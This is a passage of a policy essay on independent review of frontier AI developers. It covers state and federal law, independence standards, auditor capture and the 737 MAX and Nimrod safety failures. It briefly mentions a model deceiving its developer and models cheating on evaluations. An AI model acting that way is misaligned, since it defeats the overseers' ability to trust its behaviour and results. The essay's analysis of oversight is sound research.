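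California's SB 53 doesn't require an outside review, set a minimum level of access, or give state officials a right to examine weights or source code. A developer could comply by reporting that no outside evaluators were involved. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and explain why, as far as protecting the secrets allows. They must keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. This ban might cover assurances to an outside reviewer. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

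Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. For example, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach, one of the best-known AI incidents of the year, didn't trigger mandatory reporting, according to Goyal and colleagues, so California had no right to a report on it.

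### Three federal bills

Three bills in Congress would go further. None of them was law as of 4 December 2026, and one, the SAFE AI Act, was still a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a similar structure in all three. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones.

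| Bill | Who would look | What they would look at | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors and the new regulator | The largest developers' risk management and most advanced models | The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator | Advanced models before release | No release without approval |
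| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The developer's work from the inside | The government could block a model or limit how fast capabilities grow; developers would be liable for unintended harm to third parties |

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, began as a bipartisan House bill in July. Its sponsors wanted national rules to avoid differing state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan, one of the original cosponsors, has since proposed a revised version, and none of the three bills would now override stronger state laws. Without binding standards, an auditor might be able to show that Tern had broken its promises but not that the promises were too weak.

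Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the approval regimes in aviation and rail, where missing information can count against the applicant. Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

The SAFE AI Act would probably be the most useful for checking how Tern trained its model, because an evaluator inside the company could watch the graders being set up instead of relying on records later. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

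Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

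1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave;
2. an internal team that checks those controls;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees all of this.

The accord creates no legal requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalising self-regulation. A company that gave its auditor access only through a chat interface would face no penalty under the accord.

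The White House has since become more specific. Its "SI Force" has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, Hashim and colleagues report. Companies may well comply, since they have many reasons to stay on good terms with the government. But a developer can meet the deadline without showing the auditor its architecture.

### Objections to compelled access

Developers mainly object that outsiders could expose their trade secrets and make theft or misuse easier. NTIA, an agency in the US Commerce Department, takes both risks seriously in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), along with the risk to people whose personal data a reviewer might see. It recommends vetting researchers, monitoring and limiting their access, and using APIs to keep that access indirect. These measures help, but Goyal and colleagues point out that even through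 an API, people can work out some of a model's characteristics or extract training data.

The trade-secret objection is stronger when inspection is compulsory, because the developer no longer chooses who inspects its system. An expert who inspects Tern in March might work for a rival in September. The EU's rules reduce this risk but don't remove it, since the expert will still remember the design. Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols, and a developer can object to an expert who lacks independence. If a company under investigation wants to see unredacted documents that another company supplied, normally only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts named in advance can read them.

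The security objection is strongest for the weights. A regulator that collected copies from several developers would be a major target for spies. But it doesn't have to collect them. The FAA does its work without keeping copies of source code, and *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) examines ways to let evaluators study a model's internals securely. The Commission's power to switch off logging is harder to defend on security grounds, unless a neutral party keeps a separate log.

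Fear of theft can also be a reason to give auditors deeper access. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, told NTIA that auditors should be able to simulate what a malicious person could do with stolen weights. A tester with only the public chatbot can't run that simulation.

A reviewer often doesn't need the most dangerous material. The Commission has to specify which components it wants, so it could ask Tern for the code that would show a loop, but not for the weights.

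## What makes a reviewer independent

If an engineer reads Tern's code in confidence and reports that it contains no loop, the public can't check the report against the code. People have to judge whether the engineer is skilled enough to find a loop and whether Tern could have influenced the report.

### Three kinds of independence

IEEE (2005), an engineers' association, divides independence into three kinds in IEEE 1012, its standard for software verification and validation.

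- Technical independence: the reviewers had no part in developing the software, and they form their own view of the problem and of how the system solves it.
- Managerial independence: the reviewers belong to a separate organisation. They choose what to examine, how and when, and can report what they find without the developer's approval or pressure.
- Financial independence: an organisation other than the developer controls the review budget, so the developer can't stop the work by diverting the money.

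Financial independence in this sense depends on who controls the money, not necessarily who supplied it. If Tern paid a fixed sum into a university-run account and couldn't take it back, Tern would no longer control the budget. But the reviewer might still hope that Tern would pay for another review next year.

A reviewer can have two of these kinds of independence and lack the third. On some large projects, one company, the prime integrator, manages everything and hires both the developers and the reviewers. The reviewers have their own staff and a separate budget, which gives them technical and financial independence. But they report to the integrator, which does at least some of the development, so their managerial independence is compromised. IEEE considers this arrangement acceptable for software at the second-highest of its four levels of importance. At the highest level, where an error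 could kill people, regulations and standards generally require all three kinds.

The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* describes how NASA checked the Space Shuttle's software in the early 1990s. A safety office at the Johnson Space Center had managerial independence because it reported to the centre's director instead of to the Shuttle programme. But the programme provided part of the office's money for this work, so it had some control over how much checking the office could afford.

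The word "embedded" means something different in IEEE 1012 than in AI news. In the standard, embedded reviewers are the developer's own employees, who check their colleagues' work and have minimal independence of any kind. The embedded evaluators now starting work at AI companies belong to outside organisations. They are closer to the standard's "integrated" reviewers, who work alongside the developers and give up some technical independence for faster feedback.

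Technical independence also covers tools. IEEE lets reviewers share expensive tools, such as simulators, with the developer if they first check the tools for errors that could hide errors in the software. An AI reviewer who uses one of Tern's models to grade another is also sharing a tool. If both models learned from the same data that one kind of dangerous advice is harmless, the grader will pass that advice every time.

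### A different person or a different organisation

Some safety standards require only that a different person does the checking, while others require a different organisation.

DO-178C, the airliner software standard, marks some of its objectives "with independence". For most of these, someone other than the person who did the work has to check it. The checker can be a close colleague with the same boss, and an automated tool can do some of the checking. More objectives require independence when a failure could cause more harm.

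| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |

At Levels C and D, only quality assurance objectives require independence, and for these the checker must also have the authority to get problems corrected. At Levels A and B, someone other than the programmer must also compare the source code with the detailed requirements.

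European rail standards separate people by role. EN 50126 covers railway safety in general. EN 50128 covers software, and its successor, EN 50716, appeared in 2023. Under EN 50128, a verifier checks that each stage of the work correctly follows from the one before it, and a validator checks that the finished software does what the railway needs. An assessor then judges whether the software is safe enough for its purpose.

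At safety integrity levels 1 and 2, the same person can be verifier and validator, but can't have designed or programmed the software. At levels 3 and 4, the standard's preferred arrangement uses two people, and the validator doesn't report to the project manager. Verifiers and validators can work for the supplier. The assessor must be independent of the project and normally comes from outside the supplier, though the safety authority can accept one from inside.

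ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, sorts them by how closely they are tied to what they inspect. In the 2012 edition, a Type A body is fully separate from anyone who designs, makes, sells, owns or uses the items it inspects. A Type B body is a separate part of a larger organisation and inspects only for that organisation. A Type C body can belong to a company that makes the items and can also inspect for outside customers, but the same person can't make an item and inspect it. An inspection under ISO/IEC 17020 could therefore be done by an unrelated organisation or by employees of the company that made the item.

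EU law is stricter about notified bodies, the organisations that assess medical devices and some high-risk AI systems. Under the AI Act, a notified body must be independent of the developer, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the developer's competitors. It can't sell consultancy that would compromise its judgement, but it can use the AI systems it assesses if its operations require them.

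All of these rules let the company under review pay its reviewer. An airliner manufacturer pays the person who checks a colleague's code, and a device maker chooses its notified body and pays the fees. The rules for notified bodies forbid linking an assessor's pay to the results, but the notified body itself still earns more if manufacturers keep choosing it.

### A trial with pollution auditors

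The best evidence on whether a reviewer's independence matters comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Plants there that could pollute heavily must have an outside auditor measure their pollution three times a year and send the results to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid their own auditors.

The auditors already had to follow several rules meant to keep them honest. Their teams needed qualifications in engineering, chemistry and biology, and the regulator recertified them every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off an auditor who filed a false report.

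*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial of a different system, run with the regulator. The trial kept the usual rules for 240 of its 473 plants and made four changes for the other 233.

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of from the plant.
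3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the usual rules, many auditors reported pollution just below the legal limit. Duflo and colleagues compared the auditors' readings with repeat measurements and found that 29% falsely showed a plant within the limit. Under the new rules, the rate was 23 percentage points lower, a fall of about 80%.

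The low price of ordinary audits suggests that some auditors weren't taking all their readings. Plants under the usual rules reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost roughly 40,000.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time (9 in the first year and 15 in the second). The improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's reports under one system with its reports under the other, so better auditors can't explain all of it. These auditors evidently knew how to measure pollution but reported it more truthfully when the plant no longer hired and paid them.

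About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely pollution varies). The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the most to lose from honest readings because Gujarat's regulator reserves its harshest penalties, which can include cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit.

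The trial can't show how much of this came from central payment, because the researchers introduced the changes together. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part supports the others. Without repeat readings, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still attract business. The researchers also found some non-randomised evidence that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year.

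### How much of this applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, and AI differs from factory pollution in ways that matter.

Repeat readings worked because pollution is fairly easy to measure. A second engineer can visit the same chimney ten days later with the same kind of equipment. A second AI reviewer could rerun the tests on the same version of a model, but honest teams can get very different answers. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. A reviewer who wanted to please a developer could choose the method that suited the developer best and sincerely defend it.

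Random re-checks also work better when there are many audits. If an auditor reports falsely on ten plants and each report has an independent 20% chance of being re-checked, the auditor has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of avoiding every re-check. At the same re-check rate, an AI reviewer who completes four large reviews a year and softens one would have an 80% chance of avoiding a re-check of that review. To deter the AI reviewer equally well, a regulator would have to repeat most AI reviews, at least in part.

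Random assignment also requires a pool of reviewers to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, but very few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. The factories also cleaned up for a regulator that could punish them, whereas an honest review of Tern might lead only to a week of embarrassing news coverage.

But the incentive is the same in both industries. A reviewer whom Tern chooses and pays has a reason to write something Tern will like. The trial is good evidence that qualifications, rotation and the threat of losing a licence don't remove this incentive, but it can't be used to estimate how large the effect is in AI. AI reviewers may use gentler wording or easier tests, which would be much harder to catch than an invented pollution reading.

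### METR and free model use

METR, which has reviewed models and risk reports for several developers, does well on financial independence. METR says that donations provide most of its income and that it also has a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers.

METR's policy on donations used to be less strict. Its founder, posting as elizabethbarnes on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, excluding senior decision-makers, if these made up less than half of its funding. In the same post, the founder wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and cited its free access to models as another example of such an incentive.

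METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. Some of this free access is hard to object to, because nobody can test a model without using it, and paying the normal price would only move money from METR to the company under review.

Free access for everyday research is more of a problem because METR could lose this valuable access by upsetting a developer, even between reviews. The developer also controls part of the review's budget in practice. If Tern cut off a reviewer's free use halfway through, the reviewer might have to stop after 1,000 tasks instead of 3,000, which would raise the reviewer's upper limit on the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. A contract that fixed the allowance before testing began would largely solve this.

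Another reviewer, the research institute AVERI, has a similar policy. It is led by Miles Brundage, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. According to Mint Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives but accepts credits for using models from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Managerial independence is harder for METR to achieve than financial independence. Donations can free METR from needing a developer's money, but it still needs the developer's consent to begin a review. Although METR chooses its own methods, the developer can decide how long it gets and which questions to answer. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, for instance.

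### Accenture as evaluator and customer

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture, a large consulting company, would embed evaluators at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Its staff will test models and safeguards and assess alignment, or how well a model's aims match its developer's intentions. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

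*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. The company says pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. Anthropic is at least being candid about the conflict of interest in paying its own evaluator.

Accenture has ties to Anthropic beyond payment. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic had earlier announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude and that the two companies would jointly offer a service to help businesses adopt AI. Accenture therefore makes money by helping other companies use the models it will evaluate. A bad report on Claude could upset Anthropic, put off Accenture's clients and raise questions about work Accenture has already done for them.

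However, Accenture has annual revenue of around $70 billion, so it could survive losing Anthropic's business much more easily than a small evaluation company could. As a heavy user of Claude, it also has a reason to find out about serious faults. But it may not want to publish them, and the staff who do the evaluation may care more about next year's contract than about Accenture's total revenue.

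A month after the Accenture announcement, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out its requirements for evaluators, including that they not hold equity in the company they evaluate or be financially or operationally dependent on it. Accenture may meet this requirement if "dependent" means unable to manage without Anthropic, but probably doesn't if it means having a lot to lose.

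Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI audits borrow protections from other industries, including public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and limits on the other services an auditor can sell. American law limits the services that financial auditors can sell to companies they audit. Under a similar rule for AI, Accenture might have to choose between evaluating Claude and running a joint business with Anthropic.

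Pooled funding would also be only a partial fix unless the fund's managers assigned the evaluators as well as paying them. Developers could all pay into a fund that an outside body managed, much like the central pool in Gujarat. But if Anthropic could still choose Accenture each year, Accenture would still have a reason to remain the kind of evaluator Anthropic would choose.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

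The FrontierMath benchmark shows why the timing of funding disclosures matters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, introduced this set of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for the best earlier models. Epoch AI did not disclose until after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

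OpenAI also owned the problems it had commissioned and could see most of them and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, acknowledged that Epoch should have been more open and said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

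Epoch AI had considerable technical independence, since it organised the writing and checking of the problems. Its financial independence was weak, and the secrecy term compromised its managerial independence by letting OpenAI influence what Epoch AI could tell readers and when. The arrangement doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, but that version differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI may have given its model more computing power.

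FrontierMath measures ability, not safety. The same kind of contract would do more damage in a safety review, because readers would be even less able to check the result themselves. If they learned about the funding only after the reviewer had reassured them, they would reasonably wonder what else the reviewer had agreed not to disclose.

### CAISSI and the White House

A government reviewer doesn't need a developer's money, but it can still come under pressure. The US Commerce Department has a small division that tests advanced models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

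In November 2026, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. According to the story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), some critics fear the administration could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more prominence and money.

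The news site The Information reported in October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage CAISSI about six months earlier.

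IEEE defines a reviewer with managerial independence as one who is separate from both a project's developers and the people managing it. The White House doesn't build models, but it wants America to lead in AI and has just negotiated a voluntary safety accord with the companies that CAISSI tests, so a bad finding about one of those companies could embarrass the White House too.

CAISSI also had problems with leadership and funding. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the acting director also runs its parent institute. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase CAISSI's funding, which is probably good for testing but means that CAISSI benefits from lobbying by a company it reviews.

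CAISI also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and by August Congress was asking why. News coverage doesn't establish that the White House caused this, and an office with no leader and a tiny budget might have stopped publishing anyway. But without published reports, outsiders have little chance of noticing if somebody changes a finding.

### Independence against expertise

The main argument against requiring full independence is that a completely separate reviewer may not know enough to find anything. The US Air Force noticed part of this problem decades ago. It told the National Academies committee that outside reviewers had found errors everyone else would have missed, but that the further they were from the developers' daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the people who could use them. The committee thought reviewers were most useful when they were in constant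 contact with developers.

Finding independent AI reviewers is also difficult because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and may own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding all of these people could leave too few qualified auditors. They propose that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company under audit, while other team members could hold some if they disclosed it. This compromise seems sensible for a former engineer with a few shares, but less so for one with a large holding.

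The chance that a review exposes a serious flaw is the chance that the reviewer finds it multiplied by the chance that the reviewer then reports it. The figures below are invented to illustrate the trade-off.

| Reviewer | Finds the flaw | Reports it if found | Exposes the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete outsider | 20% | 95% | 19% |
| Well-informed reviewer whom the developer pays | 60% | 50% | 30% |
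| The same reviewer with better incentives | 60% | 90% | 54% |

On these numbers, the paid reviewer, who has a conflict of interest, is more useful than the complete outsider, even though the paid reviewer would conceal half of the serious flaws they found. But a clean report from either would provide little reassurance. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance of a serious flaw. If neither reviewer raises false alarms, a clean report should lower that chance to about 45% if it comes from the outsider and 41% if it comes from the paid reviewer. If the paid reviewer had better incentives, their clean report would lower it to 32%.

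A reviewer's chance of finding a flaw depends on the claim. The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case from public documents had almost no contact with the company, yet found an undefined top claim and an unsupported premise. An outsider can do that kind of work well. METR, however, found the flaw in Anthropic's staff survey only after the company shared the questions, and someone looking for a loop in Tern's code needs the code and enough experience to recognise one.

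A reviewer is probably least likely to report the most serious flaws, because that is when the developer has the most to lose and will press the reviewer hardest. A single average, such as the 50% in the table, does not show this. A paid reviewer might build a reputation for frankness by reporting every minor fault, but stay silent about a serious flaw that would delay a release worth billions of dollars.

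Independence and knowledge don't have to conflict as much as the table suggests. In Gujarat, skilled audit firms reported more truthfully when someone other than the companies they audited chose, paid and checked them. Tern could give a skilled reviewer close access to its staff and code while an outside body appointed the reviewer, controlled the budget and sent a second team to repeat part of the work. Even then, the reviewer would spend months among Tern's engineers and might come to see problems the way they do, which payment rules can't prevent.

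## Reviewer capture and failed reviews

Reviewer capture is a lasting bias in a reviewer's judgement towards the interests of the party they review. One example is a reviewer who starts to see problems the way Tern's engineers do and keeps doing so in review after review.

The idea of capture comes from research on regulators. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Carpenter and Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), think people diagnose capture too readily. Under their stricter definition, regulation is captured only if the industry deliberately caused it to favour its interests. But a reviewer can also come to favour a company without anyone there planning it, and the effect on a safety review may be the same.

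### Capture and three other explanations

A dangerous product may pass a review because the reviewer was captured, because the developer concealed something, or because the reviewer lacked the skill or time to find the fault. One way to distinguish capture from the other causes is to imagine giving the same reviewer the missing facts, a suitable expert and another six months. If the reviewer would then have found and reported the fault, capture isn't needed to explain the failure.

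| Cause | What an inquiry would typically find | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | The developer had important facts that it didn't give the reviewer | Powers to inspect, and penalties for false answers |
| Lack of skill | The reviewer saw the fault and didn't recognise it | Better-qualified reviewers |
| Lack of time | Nobody got round to the relevant file | More staff or a later deadline |
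| Capture | The reviewer recognised problems and repeatedly let them go | Someone other than the developer choosing, paying and checking the reviewer |

A remedy for one cause of failed reviews may do nothing for another. Changing auditors every three years won't uncover a file that the company has hidden, and a legal right to see the file is little use if the reviewer doesn't want to read it.

Reviewers can be captured through repeat business, as with the Gujarat auditors whom the factories chose and paid. They can also be captured through their career plans, since an evaluator who hopes to work at Tern next year has a reason not to annoy the company now. A third route is a shared outlook, which requires no payment. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this "cultural capture", in which regulators adopt an industry's view because they identify with its people, respect them or know them socially.

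The last route to capture is dependence on the developer for information. If Tern decides which documents and staff its reviewer sees, the reviewer may learn to ask only for things that Tern gives willingly. This is easy to confuse with concealment, in which the reviewer asks the right question and gets a false answer, but a reviewer who has stopped asking may have been captured.

### What the FAA knew about MCAS

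The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are the best-documented recent example of a failed safety review, and the failure had more than one cause. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS used only one sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two such sensors.

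On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, a faulty sensor led MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. In March 2019, a faulty sensor reading also triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed and killed 157 people. These details come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

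Boeing employees did much of the certification work as the FAA's delegates. The committee traced what they knew and what reached the agency.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic" | Four delegates knew of this evidence, but the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA |
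| 2013 | Staff planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid extra certification work and pilot training | A delegate agreed to the plan; the committee had no evidence that the FAA heard of it |
| 2015–2016 | A delegate asked whether one faulty sensor could mislead MCAS; a delegate also raised concerns about repeated activation | The concerns stayed inside Boeing |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed | The officials who agreed, hours later, to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual didn't know about the redesign |

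Federal guidance assumed pilots would respond to such a problem within four seconds, so the simulator result contradicted an assumption behind the safety assessment. But Boeing was not required to share the result, and the committee acknowledges that the delegates' silence did not always break FAA rules.

The FAA's own test pilots knew about the more powerful version of MCAS, as Insurance Journal (2020) reported from an inspector general's timeline of the certification. The FAA engineer who reviewed the system's safety assessment did not, according to The Columbian, so one office lacked information it needed that another office had.

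Boeing had also influenced how closely the FAA examined MCAS. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) explains that the software didn't get a detailed review because Boeing indicated early in development that it would rarely activate. The FAA relied on manufacturers to identify significant changes to older aircraft, and Boeing didn't identify MCAS as one. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, quotes the inspector general's conclusion that the FAA therefore did not focus on it.

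FAA engineers began asking detailed questions about MCAS in January 2019, after the first crash. They concluded that Boeing's safety assessment was so unclear and incomplete that an independent reviewer could not have used it to fully understand how MCAS worked. Their report was still under management review when the second aircraft crashed.

### Whether the FAA was captured

The House committee blames the FAA's weak oversight on "regulatory capture". Its best evidence is that FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's own technical experts and sided with Boeing. One such dispute was about lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787. In a 2020 draft survey of FAA safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much certification work to industry, and 49% thought safety concerns would not be addressed.

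In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The delegates had the skill to judge MCAS, and some had the facts, but their employer controlled their careers, which made them highly vulnerable to capture.

Capture is harder to show in the FAA engineers' handling of MCAS, because they couldn't give in to Boeing over a redesign they didn't know about. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found in its final report of February 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But it also found that the FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in old aircraft, that communication was bad, and that the delegation system did not ensure that Boeing's delegates were adequately independent.

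Lack of staff made this worse. Gates reports that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 47 people, including 25 engineers and technical project managers, while Boeing's delegated organisation had 1,500. An office of that size could hardly check everything itself on a schedule set largely by the manufacturer, so it had to rely on others to identify what mattered.

The MCAS failure therefore looks mainly like concealment, which the FAA's thin staffing and dependence on Boeing allowed to succeed. The delegates are the clearest evidence of capture. The crashes might have been prevented if Boeing had been required to report every increase in the software's power and the FAA, not Boeing, had decided which changes were significant. An engineer who knew about the redesign, the single sensor and the ten-second test would have had good reason to stop the approval.

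An AI developer could create the same problem by telling its reviewer that a new model was a minor update. If Tern described a loop through its model's layers as "an efficiency improvement", a reviewer who relied on Tern to flag important changes might never look at the code.

### Delegation since the crashes

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, kept delegation but requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gives the FAA a say in who becomes a delegate. It also allows larger penalties for putting undue pressure on delegates, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Boeing had recently settled two cases involving such pressure for $1.21 million, a small sum for a company of its size.

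The law didn't change behaviour immediately. The Senate Commerce Committee had found that Boeing "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. Those tests were part of returning the MAX to service, after two crashes and with much of the world watching. In a later report based on whistleblowers' accounts, the committee wrote that the FAA was still investigating undue pressure on delegates. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegated unit had made retaliation harder but still possible, for example through pay decisions.

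The FAA agreed to all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, but the inspector general's office still lists two as open. One is to update the rule on new technology in existing aircraft models. MCAS passed certification because of a weakness in that rule.

The FAA has returned some of Boeing's authority to certify its own aircraft. The FAA had taken over the final approval of individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and of 787s in 2022. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) describes how the FAA and Boeing took weekly turns at these checks from September 2025. The FAA said that both were making similar findings, and in July 2026 it let Boeing resume certifying all new aircraft of both types. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the safety review lasted eight months.

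Taking turns is a sensible way to test a delegate, but Boeing and the FAA checked different aircraft in different weeks, so similar results don't show that they would have agreed about the same aircraft. Boeing's staff also knew about the comparison. The test would be stronger if both inspected some of the same aircraft without seeing each other's findings.

The authority restored in 2026 covers airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a particular aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. The MCAS failure was in the approval of the MAX's original design, so inspectors could have checked every aircraft perfectly against that design and still passed them all.

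### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably leaked onto an exposed hot pipe, a danger that the aircraft's existing safety case should have identified. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had prepared the safety case with the Ministry of Defence team that managed the Nimrod, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

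The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers (*The Nimrod Review*, 2009). He blamed incompetence, complacency and cynicism.

The failure was partly due to concealment. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a summary of the review, describes handover meetings in 2004 at which BAE gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards it had left "open" or "unclassified". An open hazard was one that nobody had yet shown to be under control, and many of these entries had only a vague recommendation for further work. The ministry's team and QinetiQ's representatives left the meetings falsely reassured.

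QinetiQ could have discovered this by reading BAE's reports. The inquiry found that QinetiQ had read none of them before it supported signing off the work, and criticised its approach as lax and compliant. The usual financial explanation for capture doesn't fit well, because QinetiQ was advising the ministry, not BAE. But the ministry's team also wanted a finished safety case, so QinetiQ might have irritated its client by delaying it.

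A shared outlook is a more convincing explanation, because the Nimrod had been flying for decades. If everyone thinks they already know the answer, the safety case becomes paperwork to complete, and an adviser who agrees has little reason to read it closely. It isn't clear from the summary whether this was capture or carelessness, which would look much the same from outside.

Two ordinary precautions would probably have exposed the problem. QinetiQ could have refused to support any report it had not read, and the ministry could have required a count of open hazards on the first page. By December 2009, the government had accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in the *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), including a new independent authority for military airworthiness. Such an authority can counter a shared outlook only if its staff are willing to doubt an aircraft that everyone else trusts.

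### The Cambrian line

In October 2017, a train on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales passed through a temporary 30 km/h speed restriction at about 80 km/h. The restriction was there to give people at a level crossing enough warning of a train. Nobody was hurt, and the driver noticed just afterwards that something was wrong with the speed limits on his display.

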